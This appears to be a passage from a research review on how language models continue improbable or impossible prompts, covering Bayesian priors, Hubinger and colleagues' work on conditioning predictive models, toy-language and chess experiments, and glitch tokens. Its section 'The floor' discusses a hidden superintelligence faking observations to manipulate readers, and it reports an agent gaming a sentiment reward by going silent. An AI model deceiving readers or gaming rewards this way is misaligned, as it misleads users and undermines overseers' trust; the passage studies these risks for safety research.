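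Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, study this effect in police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. With 23 witnesses it is barely above 50%, because such agreement almost certainly means that the line-up was biased. This result fits a rule of the ancient Jewish court of 23 judges, which freed a defendant if all the judges found him guilty of a capital crime.

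More detail therefore doesn't count against a rival explanation that accounts for the detail equally well. The prompt explanation is especially hard to rule out with detail, since a prompt writer can produce anything a user can type. But the calculation depends on how often prompt writers actually produce such detail. Suppose the user adds a cookie notice, a misspelled caption and half an advertisement for garden furniture. If 30% of genuine reports contain clutter like this but only one prompt or story in a thousand does, the probability of genuine contact rises from 1% to about 75%. The trick would stop working once it became common enough to change the predictor's estimate of how often prompts contain clutter.

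The choice of explanation matters only as far as it changes the continuation. If the predictor treats the report as part of a novel, the continuation might still be informative, because a careful novelist would try to describe what governments would really do. But if it treats the report as part of a prompt, the most probable next sentence may be "Describe how governments respond over the following year", which gives the user an instruction instead of an answer.

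### When the small number itself may be wrong

These results depend heavily on the priors. If the prior for genuine contact were one in a million, the same as fiction's, instead of one in a billion, its probability would be 48% after the report and 91% after the endorsements.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we should rarely take such small numbers at face value. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe X at one in a billion, this is really the probability of X given that the report's argument A is sound. The full probability is

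$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so P(X) is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some errors appear only in extreme conditions. For nine years, an elementary search routine in Java's standard library had a bug that appears only when the list is very long.

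Doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate could lower the estimate or raise it, but when the estimate is extremely small, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, for which a physicist spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that black holes would cause a disaster. If there were even a one in a billion chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 10^−18, or 10^22 times higher. Additional arguments can reduce the doubt if they are independent of the original one, but they can never remove it.

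An ideal predictor would allow for flaws in every argument it relied on. People who try to guess its priors may not do the same for their own arguments, so they may underestimate how seriously it would take a strange premise.

If the predictor did accept the premise, the formula would also change its confidence in the argument that made the premise improbable. In Ord and colleagues' example, the probability that the argument was flawed rises from 0.1% to 99.9% if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the predictor gave contact a low prior mainly because of a calculation that civilisations are extremely rare. Genuine contact would be strong evidence against that calculation, so the predictor should also raise its probability that other civilisations exist and that astronomers will soon find more signals. Its output would therefore not tell a user what would follow from contact "with everything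 else as we know it".

### Other explanations for a strange prompt

Hubinger and colleagues ask what a very good predictor would do with the prompts that AI safety researchers might want to use. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will record. The model's "camera" is the process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and then to training data. Their main example is a prompt that presents a full solution to the alignment problem, or how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

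A prompt with a future date could lead to two different predictions. If the camera also covers text that someone might collect later, the predictor can predict how the world would change between now and that date. If the camera stops at the end of the training data, a contact report dated 2035 must be a present-day text with a false date, and is probably fiction. Hubinger and colleagues guess that the models of early 2023 mostly worked the second way, partly because of some informal tests with future-dated text. They see no reason this must stay true, since training data already come from many different dates and developers sometimes train a model further on newer text.

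A predictor limited to text that someone could have written by now is difficult to use for advanced research. A full solution to alignment, for example, is even less probable today than in 2050. Strange explanations for a text can become relatively more likely as its content becomes less probable.

Inconsistent details also point to fiction. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor might take a video with subtle violations of the laws of physics for a scene from an animated film. A contact report would have the same problem if it described a reply from aliens 40 light-years away to a message we sent last spring. Even consistent text can be ambiguous. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a real book or of an April Fools' post. They are optimistic about this problem and suggest adding more observations, such as detailed reviews, news coverage and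 cryptographically signed statements by researchers. As in the contact example, these should make fiction much less likely but may increase the probability of the prompt explanation.

The paper's conclusion about prompts is more tentative. Once the training data include examples of people prompting language models, a predictor could respond to an improbable prompt by predicting what a longer version of that prompt would contain. Alice avoided this kind of problem in the earlier story because she knew that Charlie had made up the opening, but a base model receives the prompt as ordinary text, with nothing to mark it as made up.

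One could try to write prompts that no predictor can distinguish from real documents. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but it may be unable to recover them from their product in any reasonable time. A document from a more advanced future might contain such factors, which a user today couldn't supply. The user could leave them out to avoid an obvious mistake, but the predictor may notice that exactly the parts that are hard to fake are missing.

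They would prefer a model that continues the text as if it had really appeared on the internet, even when the model can detect that it is being used. Training data may not favour this behaviour over predicting the rest of the prompt, so they expect inductive bias to determine which one a model learns. They also point out that this problem makes a model useless for most purposes, which gives companies a strong reason to solve it.

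A related problem arises when a model writes a long continuation and its own words become part of the context. If it can recognise them as its own, almost any next sentence is a correct prediction, because the model writes whatever it predicts. Knowledge of the outside world would then do little to constrain the rest of the continuation.

### The floor

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the explanation that an AI wrote the text. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly involved a computer. Similarly, if a prompt presents extraordinarily good research, its most probable author may be an AI, and the predictor will then continue as that AI would. If that AI is trying to manipulate its readers, the continuation could be dangerous even if the predictor is less capable than the AI it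 imitates.

The training data need not contain any text by such an AI. It is enough that the predictor gives some probability to its existence. Let s be the probability that a manipulating superintelligence already exists, r the probability that it would then bring about the observations in the prompt, and h the probability that these observations come about in an ordinary way. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{manipulating AI} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{ordinary source} \mid \text{prompt})} \approx \frac{s \times r}{h}$$

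Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could fake any observation and would know which ones we were going to use, so r is close to 1. The manipulating AI then becomes the most likely source once h falls below s, so s is the floor below which a prompt is no longer safe. If s is one in a million and a research result has an h of one in a thousand, the probability that the manipulating AI produced it is only 0.1%. For a full solution to alignment within a year, h might be one in a hundred million, which raises that probability to 99%.

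It is hard to get around the floor by describing a world without advanced AI. A prompt could mention a disaster that destroyed the world's computer chip factories, or even a nuclear war that AI safety researchers survived. Such an event would make it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI later, but an AI that already exists could fake the news of it too. The extra condition lowers h and leaves s unchanged.

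Asking for research one year at a time doesn't help either if the user feeds each year's output into the next prompt. A year of research that appears overnight is less probable than the same research spread over a year, so h falls with every step. If each step divides h by 100, four steps reduce it from 1 to one in a hundred million. This has a limit because the predictor would eventually assign a high probability to the correct explanation, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. But it might not assign a high probability to such a predictor being trustworthy.

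*Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier post on the same idea, gives an example of this problem. A prompt writer simulates a researcher called Alice, who might be helpful, deceptive or merely overconfident. To rule out overconfidence, the prompt says that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. But a deceptive Alice could have taken over the world and manipulated the researchers and the programs, so the post suggests asking her for some of the proofs and checking them ourselves. It later recommends short, vague prompts for getting a deceptive Alice to reveal herself, because the predictor will fill in the most probable details and each detail the user invents could be wrong.

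### How solid is the floor?

If s and r are above zero, a floor follows directly from Bayes' rule, but its height depends on three numbers that nobody knows.

The assumption that r is close to 1 is probably the weakest. A superintelligence that could fake any observation would not necessarily fake this one. A hidden AI might have a reason to publish a false solution to alignment, since people would use the solution to build other AIs, but it has much less reason to invent a radio signal from another star. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the floor falls in proportion to r.

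Here h is the probability that an ordinary source would produce a text with this content, not the probability of the exact wording. The probability of the exact wording is tiny whether an AI or a person writes the text, so it mostly cancels.

That probability may be higher than it seems, because the world could differ slightly from the predictor's picture of it. Hubinger and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, and note that it would limit how improbable the prompt could be and therefore how strange the prediction could get. In their example, a predictor given an unusually good piece of alignment research might infer that the field is further along than it had estimated, and continue with the work of ordinary researchers in that slightly different world. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a related post, gives a simpler example: if a prompt calls for a lot of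 paperclips, the likeliest explanation is that someone buys them from a shop. The likeliest explanation isn't always the intended one, though. In another of the post's examples, a person arranges to receive a password from their future self but instead gets a note that says "Do not mess with time".

Ord and colleagues' formula shows how much a mild explanation can matter. Suppose the predictor gives a full solution this year a probability of one in a billion if its picture of alignment research is accurate. It also gives a one in 100,000 chance that the field is far more advanced than it looks, in which case a solution would have a 1% chance. That possibility raises h to about one in ten million. If s is one in a million, the manipulating AI still has a probability of 91% when r is 1, but only 9% when r is 1%, so which explanation is more probable depends on r, which we can only guess at.

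The same doubt applies to s, because a predictor that can't be sure about the state of alignment research also can't be sure that no company has secretly built a superintelligence. The prediction depends on the predictor's own estimate of s, which may differ from its users' estimate. If the predictor considers nuclear war much less likely than its users do, a prompt that they think is well above the floor could be below it.

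Readers of *Conditioning Generative Models* disagreed about this. One worried that in most of the very improbable futures that fit a prompt, a deceptive AI has already taken over and is staging strange events to influence whoever runs the predictor. This worry was based partly on the dangers of Solomonoff's prior. The reply was that a language model's prior comes from vast amounts of text about the world, and that people doing something odd may well be more probable than an AI staging it. Neither side gave numbers. The reply is reasonable for moderately strange prompts, where ordinary human behaviour can account for the text. It is less reassuring for extremely strange prompts, because h keeps falling as prompts get stranger, while s doesn't.

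So the argument shows that an ideal predictor would attribute a strange enough prompt to a manipulating AI, if it gave any weight to such an AI producing the text. It leaves open whether useful research prompts are nearly that strange.

### AI as an ordinary author

In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues used chess as their example of a field in which great strength indicates a machine. Mathematics has since become another. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it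 with several checking programs the next day.

Before such proofs existed, a predictor that read "The following paper proves the Riemann hypothesis" should have expected a mistake. Mathematicians had tried and failed for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Suppose that one such paper in ten thousand is correct, and that a complete machine check passes every correct proof but only one flawed proof in a million. A flawed proof might pass if someone stated the theorem wrongly in Lean, for example. A paper that passes is then correct with a probability of 99%, because flawed proofs pass so rarely. This holds only if the check really took place, and a prompt can include a report of a check that never happened.

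Once error is ruled out, the remaining question is who wrote the proof. According to Williams, seventeen million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, so the length alone makes a human author very unlikely. A shorter proof would leave more doubt about who wrote it. In the same week, IANS (2026) reported that a second mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced by human reasoning.

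An AI author has also become probable for much less spectacular work. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. Putting a person's name on the paper doesn't ensure that a user will see how a human mathematician would think. Most publishers don't accept AI tools as authors, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), so AI may have done most of the work on a paper that carries a human name. The paper that settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026 lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

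These developments support the prediction that strong work will suggest an AI author, and they lower the quality of work needed to suggest one. But they also weaken the inference from an AI author to a hidden, manipulative one. In early 2023, a brilliant proof by an AI would have suggested that someone had secretly built a system far beyond anything known. Now the most likely explanation is that a researcher used a commercial model and said so publicly. Ordinary AI therefore increases h. If people working alone had a one in a thousand chance of settling some famous conjecture this year, and people working with known AI systems have a one in ten chance, then h is now about a hundred times larger, and a prompt that presents such a proof is that much further above the floor.

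Alignment research may not benefit as much, because no program can check whether a proposed solution would work. More capable AI also makes it more plausible that a dangerous system exists, which raises s. Even if the predictor attributes a text to an ordinary AI, the predictor's continuation is only as trustworthy as that AI.

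## Controlled experiments: what trained networks do after impossible prompts

When researchers write the training data themselves, they know exactly which prompts are impossible and can test how a trained network responds to them. With real text, they would first have to show that the training data contain nothing similar, which is rarely feasible.

The simplest experiments use the toy language aⁿbⁿ, in which every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Its counting rule requires as many a's as b's, and its order rule forbids an a after a b. The experiments test rule extrapolation, which is whether a network still follows one rule after the prompt has broken the other. For example, the prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule, but the network can still satisfy the counting rule by adding an a.

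### Similar loss, different behaviour

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on every text in this language up to length 256, then tested it on all 256 strings of eight letters. Five of these strings can begin a text in the language (eight a's, or four to seven a's followed by b's). The other 251 are impossible prompts. The transformer's continuations obeyed the counting rule for 43.7% of them, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

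They also trained two versions of the network with extra examples of impossible prompts. The continuations in the helpful examples made the numbers of a's and b's equal, while those in the misleading examples left one extra a or b. The extra training scored only the continuations, so it didn't teach the networks to produce impossible openings.

| Training data | Validation loss | Counting rule obeyed | Range across seeds |
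|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| With misleading examples | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The losses differ slightly, and the network with the helpful examples has the lowest. But no one could tell from a gap of 0.0024 that one network always breaks the rule and another usually keeps it. This is the non-identifiability from learning theory, observed in trained networks. The normal training data don't favour any continuation of an impossible prompt, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

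The baselines for judging the 43.7% score are low. Reizinger and colleagues compare it with zero, the score of an untrained network. Mészáros and colleagues, who ran a larger set of experiments on the same language, use a baseline of 15%, the score of a model that picks every token at random. A network that ended every text immediately would score 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's. A linear model tested by Mészáros and colleagues did this and got the same score.

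A network can do much better without ever adding the missing a to "bbaab". One of the short programs from the discussion of simplicity priors waits for a b, then writes b's until there are at least as many b's as a's. It corrects a surplus of a's but not a surplus of b's. It would succeed on 158 of the 251 prompts (62.9%), the same score as the best of Reizinger and colleagues' 20 normal networks. This could be a coincidence. Checking would require separate scores for the prompts with too many a's and those with too many b's, but the published averages combine them.

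### The effect of architecture

Mészáros and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, its recent extension xLSTM, and Mamba, a newer design that replaces the transformer's attention with a running state. On aⁿbⁿ, all four followed both rules perfectly after possible prompts. After impossible ones, the transformer followed the counting rule 66% of the time, xLSTM 44%, the LSTM 38% and Mamba 30%. Mamba did hardly better than a network that simply stops. The transformer scored best despite having the highest test loss of the four, at 0.022 against 0.019.

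They repeated the test on five other languages. In each case the prompt broke one rule, and the test was whether the network would keep the other:

| Language | Rule left to keep | Chance | Transformer | xLSTM | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 45% | 68% | 86% | 59% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 7% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
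| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 66% | 44% | 38% | 30% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 19% | 12% | 7% | 10% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets pair up and nest | 13% | 98% | 69% | 54% | 64% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses | Brackets pair up | 13% | 98% | 77% | 100% | 68% |

The transformer is best on three languages and worst on two. Its failures on the first two languages have little to do with impossible prompts, because even after possible prompts it got the number of a's right only 39% and 16% of the time. Transformers are well known to have trouble telling odd numbers from even ones.

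These figures are less precise than they look. Each is an average over only five seeds, and on aⁿbⁿ the standard deviation between seeds was 16 percentage points for the transformer, 25 for xLSTM and 21 for the LSTM. The transformer's lead over Mamba is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over xLSTM could be. Mészáros and colleagues also report the largest accuracies instead of typical ones, reasoning that tiny changes in test loss can come with large changes in behaviour. That may be one reason their transformer scored 66% and Reizinger and colleagues' scored 44%.

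They also left out continuations that never ended. The other short program writes b's forever if the prompt already has too many of them, so leaving out those cases would give it a perfect score.

In a small pilot study, people also continued impossible prompts after seeing three example texts. They kept the counting rule more often than chance but less often than the transformer did. So keeping the rule isn't obviously the natural continuation, even for people.

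### Chess positions that never occurred in training

Chess provides a richer test because a program can check whether a move is legal and estimate how good it is. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranks highest. They started with about 528 million positions and removed any in which a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can arise in real games when a pawn is promoted, but none were in the training data.

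On ordinary positions, the network always made a legal move and matched Stockfish's top move 56% of the time. On the two kinds of position missing from training, about 97% of its moves were legal, but only about 30% matched Stockfish's top move. In the most extreme test, on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's top move.

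The network probably lost less skill than the 2% suggests, because a board full of knights offers many moves and many of them may be good. On puzzles, where usually only one move is good, the network found it in 68% of the positions of the missing kinds and 71% of the ordinary ones. But puzzles are a favourable test, since the best move stands out.

Changing the goal of the game hurt the network's performance more. In the variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every White piece instead of giving checkmate. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it won only 107 of 500 games and finished behind five weakened versions of a chess engine. It had learned how pieces move separately enough from the rest of the game to apply those rules on unfamiliar boards, but the goals it played toward depended more on the kind of game it had trained on.

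Someone who checked only whether the chess network's moves were legal would notice little wrong with it, as would someone who judged the contact report only by its prose.

### A teacher that stops talking

The networks described so far only continued a prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested what happens when a second system searches for continuations that a predictor doesn't rule out. Their theorem about Solomonoff's prior implies that such a system can switch to simple, inhuman behaviour while staying close to the predictor in KL divergence. The experiment used Mixtral, an open-weight language model.

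Mixtral's base model played a student, and a fine-tuned agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Cohen and colleagues built the agent so that its KL divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

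The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so mutual silence produces a steady reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, because after several empty lines the base model predicts more of them and staying silent adds almost no divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the agent was silent less consistently.

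Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do what the base model would do in only one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, this behaviour is more likely under the base model than in the training data, and the agent exploited the difference.

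This is weaker evidence than in the toy languages because the true frequency is a guess. For example, web pages include worksheets and templates in which the speakers' lines are blank. A base model trained on these pages might continue a run of empty lines because the transcript could be one of these documents, and that would not be an error.

The experiment confirms only part of the theorem's argument: a real base model can assign some probability to simple behaviour that a trusted person would avoid, and an optimiser can reach that behaviour without moving far from the base model. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't confirmed that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, which is another step in the argument. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. The experiment also didn't involve waiting for an unprecedented event, which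 is the situation the theorem is about. Cohen and colleagues consider both the base model and the fine-tuning too weak to test the theorem directly.

Lengthening a conversation while keeping the same total divergence budget lowers the divergence per token, but it did not make the agents behave more normally. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often in longer conversations, and the 20-nat agents were silent even more often, because the switch adds to the total divergence only once. Divergence per token can therefore be a misleading measure of how normal an agent's behavior is.

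### Learning an unseen task from examples

A user who can supply examples may not need the training data to cover the task. Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning failed on concepts missing from training, but in newer experiments it sometimes succeeded.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks in which the answer is a weighted sum of ten numbers. The network has to work out the weights from up to 50 examples. Each set of weights is a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. An angle of 180 degrees would include every task.

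Networks trained on angles below about 120 degrees did well only on tasks from the training region, although they began to show some ability outside it at 45 degrees. Networks trained on angles above 120 degrees did equally well on all tasks, including those in almost the opposite direction. With noisy examples, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

The gap in the training data is smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a region of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all tasks. A region of 45 degrees contains only about 0.7%, so the partial success there is more surprising than the full success at 120 degrees.

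On new tasks, these networks also outperformed the ideal Bayesian predictor for their training distribution. That predictor assigns zero probability to every task outside the training region, so it cannot choose one, however many examples it is given. At best, it picks the closest task inside the region. The networks did better because they did not match this predictor exactly. At least in this case, fitting the training distribution more closely would have made them worse.

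But when there were few examples, the specialised networks did better on familiar tasks than ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method, because they had already learned roughly which weights to expect.

What a trained network does after an impossible prompt seems to depend on how varied its training tasks were. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a very simple transformer. The network can learn tasks that had zero probability in training if they lie between several low-dimensional subspaces (such as flat planes in ordinary space) that the training tasks came from, but not if the training tasks all came from one subspace. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further and describes a network trained only on synthetic sequences that share some statistics with text but none of its words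 or grammar, so everything the network learns about real language comes from the text in its context.

Large language models can also fail on inputs that are only fairly modestly different from what they were taught. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models an artificial language, either with examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and tested them on five other languages that were increasingly different from it. Both methods worked well only for the closest of the five.

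Sometimes the task is familiar and only the instruction is new. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but mostly "undo" in a model's coding data. Suppose the word favours the wrong task by 10 nats and each example favours the right one by 2. After ten examples, the right task is ahead by 10 nats, or 22,000 to 1. If every example instead came with its own strange instruction that favoured the wrong task by 3 nats, each added example would put the right task further behind. Their theorem for the single-instruction case assumes that a network extends its scores from familiar instructions to the new one in a well-behaved way. They acknowledge that the training distribution alone doesn't determine how the network extends them.

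### Learned and true probabilities

A network may also assign the wrong probabilities to possible texts. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, tested this with a language made up of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English. They chose the probability of each number, trained a small transformer on a sample a tenth the size of the language, and compared its probabilities with the true ones.

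When the probability of a number rose and fell in a cycle of ten, the network learned the pattern almost perfectly, and the KL divergence fell from 0.43 to 0.007. The last word of a number shows its position in such a cycle. With a cycle of three, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 should have been about 14 times as probable as those that leave a remainder of 2, but the network gave them all roughly the same probability, and the divergence did not improve. The wording of "twenty-five" and "twenty-six" doesn't show their remainders, so the network would have had to do arithmetic.

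It also overestimated short numbers such as "one" and "one hundred", which often occur inside longer ones. The backoff model made a similar mistake with "interstellar Francisco".

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) asked whether such errors are predictable. They trained transformers on artificial sequences from known families of sources and calculated what an exact Bayesian predictor for each family would predict. In one family, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently. For the test, they scrambled which symbol stood for which pair, so this independence no longer held.

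Both predictors continued to predict as if there were two independent patterns. By calculation, this mistake should raise their long-run loss 2.24 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the gap was 2.31 bits for the transformer and 2.30 for the Bayesian predictor. This is a severe error, given that guessing evenly among 64 symbols has a total loss of 6 bits per symbol, and a longer sequence would not have fixed it.

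Unlike Goddard and colleagues' networks, this transformer kept to the assumptions of its training data even when the prompt didn't fit them. Every training sequence had used the same pairing of symbols, so nothing in training taught it to use another. More varied training again changed the result. When Feder and Urbanke instead gave each training sequence a different hidden pairing, the larger networks learned to infer it from the context.

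The same study shows that a network can learn its own smoothing rule. In one family, some symbols are common in every context. When a symbol appeared for the first time, a network trained on this family used its observations from other contexts and did 0.79 bits better than an even guess. In another family, contexts share no preferred symbols, and the network trained on it gained less than 0.0005 bits. The first network had learned something like backoff, and the second something closer to add-one smoothing. Here the training data did determine the rule, because they contained many sequences in which a symbol was new.

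### Falling back to an average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* found that networks tend to fall back to an average answer on unfamiliar inputs. The paper's explanation is that such inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input, and those constants are close to the average answer.

This evidence has limits for language models. Seven of the study's eight datasets contain images and the other contains product reviews, and all the networks classified inputs or estimated quantities instead of generating text. The paper also reports exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

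A network may also fall back on the average of a group. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested five architectures on the board game Othello and on a simple game of moving along a line. All five were worse at distinguishing positions with the same legal next moves than positions with different ones. Training on next-move prediction rewards a network for identifying legal moves, so it can treat positions with the same legal moves alike even if they differ in other ways. Ranga and colleagues' network similarly gave the same probability to numbers it couldn't tell apart.

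Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, may have found another default. In his artificial language, most invented nouns referred to things with a fixed shape, as "ball" does in English. Small transformers learned the shape for every noun in training but scored about 51% on new nouns, where chance was 50%. That is weak evidence of a failure, because the test required the particular shape of an object the network had never encountered, so even an ideal predictor would have had to guess. A more informative result is that accuracy fell to between 14% and 24%, well below chance, when some nouns had a fixed texture instead and the prompt gave only the noun without its usual sentence. Cacioli suggests that the networks may have defaulted to shape or learned only sentence templates.

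None of this means that language models usually give average answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that they learn probabilities that depend on context, and attributes bland output mostly to companies' choices when turning models into products. Even far from the training data, the fallback is often only partial. If the chess network had played the most common moves from its training data on boards full of knights, most of those moves would have been illegal.

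### From small networks to large ones

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. Reizinger and colleagues' transformer has five layers, and the text in its training set would fit in a short book. Such results may not apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that a large model will behave sensibly after impossible prompts, because large models have the same training objective as small ones.

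Scores on aⁿbⁿ differ by 22 points between two studies of small transformers, so we can't use them to estimate how often a large model would keep a rule. Even the direction of a result can depend on the network's size. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks on texts that solve the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give correct solutions half of the probability. On the main set of texts, networks with fewer than 86 million parameters gave them about half. At 86 million, correct solutions got 59% when the errors were random. Tests of only the smaller networks would therefore have led to the conclusion that networks don't prefer correct solutions.

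When the errors followed a consistent false rule, however, networks of every size failed to favour the correct solutions. In networks with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, a false rule they could learn to apply lowered the correct share from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it.

More varied data may matter as much as more parameters. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks to apply abstract rules in which each word plays a role. In some training sets, particular words always had the same role, and the test reversed these roles. Networks trained on only 100 words failed the test, while those trained on a larger vocabulary followed the rule. Large language models train on far more varied text than any of these networks, which is a reason to expect them to extrapolate better.

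That argument is strongest when an unfamiliar situation combines familiar rules. In the toy language, the experimenters decide which rule the prompt breaks and which still applies, so they can mark each continuation as right or wrong. Nobody could say in advance which political regularities would still hold after confirmed contact.

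## Observations of large models: rare inputs and situations without precedent

Researchers can rarely prove that a prompt has no precedent in a large model's training data, but anyone who has the training text can count how often a single token occurs in it. Some tokens almost never appear.

### Tokens that training almost skipped

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build it separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one the model trains on. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's training text gets a token that the model hardly ever encounters. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose tokenizer later models reused.

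Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched about two dozen models for under-trained tokens. They used repetitive prompts to test whether a model could repeat a given token, which would have a high probability of coming next if it were a normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary failed the test.

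The failures depend on the training data. Two open models, GPT-NeoX and OLMo, use the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX trained on the data its developers used to build the tokenizer, and only 10 of 993 suspicious tokens failed. OLMo trained on different data, and 178 failed.

A token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding. In models with separate embeddings for reading and writing, the data change a token's reading embedding only when the token occurs. If it never occurs, the embedding stays near its small starting value or shrinks toward zero under weight decay, so the network's reaction to the token depends on how the developers set up training. The data do affect how likely the network is to write the token. Because the token is never the right answer, training pushes its probability down everywhere, and the probability stays low even when a prompt calls for the token.

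The difference between known and unknown tokens is gradual. OLMo's developers published its training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the model's token embeddings with how often each token appeared in that data. The two were strongly correlated across ten orders of magnitude.

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-2. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of such "glitch tokens" in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one example, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but describes "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts. Without changing the model, they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens in ten models. In those cases the model could already handle the text, and the token was causing the error.

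Their definition of a glitch token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's because it includes any token that a model can't repeat, spell or count the letters of. 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary meets this definition, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.4% for its predecessor. Many of the additional failures are probably due more to spelling than to rarity.

A rare token leaves very little information missing, and the rest of the prompt usually helps to supply it. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) examines the opposite case, prompts that provide almost no information. The researchers gave models openings such as "Actually," or a single full stop, without the usual chat format. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming or mathematics 52% of the time. Meta's Llama models tended to write stories, DeepSeek's models often produced religious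 text, and Qwen's produced multiple-choice questions. These tendencies persisted across different prompts.

Comparing continuations is a rough way to recognise a model's default. If a model continues a report of alien contact much as it continues a prompt containing only a full stop, the report has had little influence. If several models each continue the report in their own characteristic way, the differences probably come from how their developers trained them. But agreement between models wouldn't prove that the data support the answer, because the models could share a default.

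### When the right answer is an improbable string

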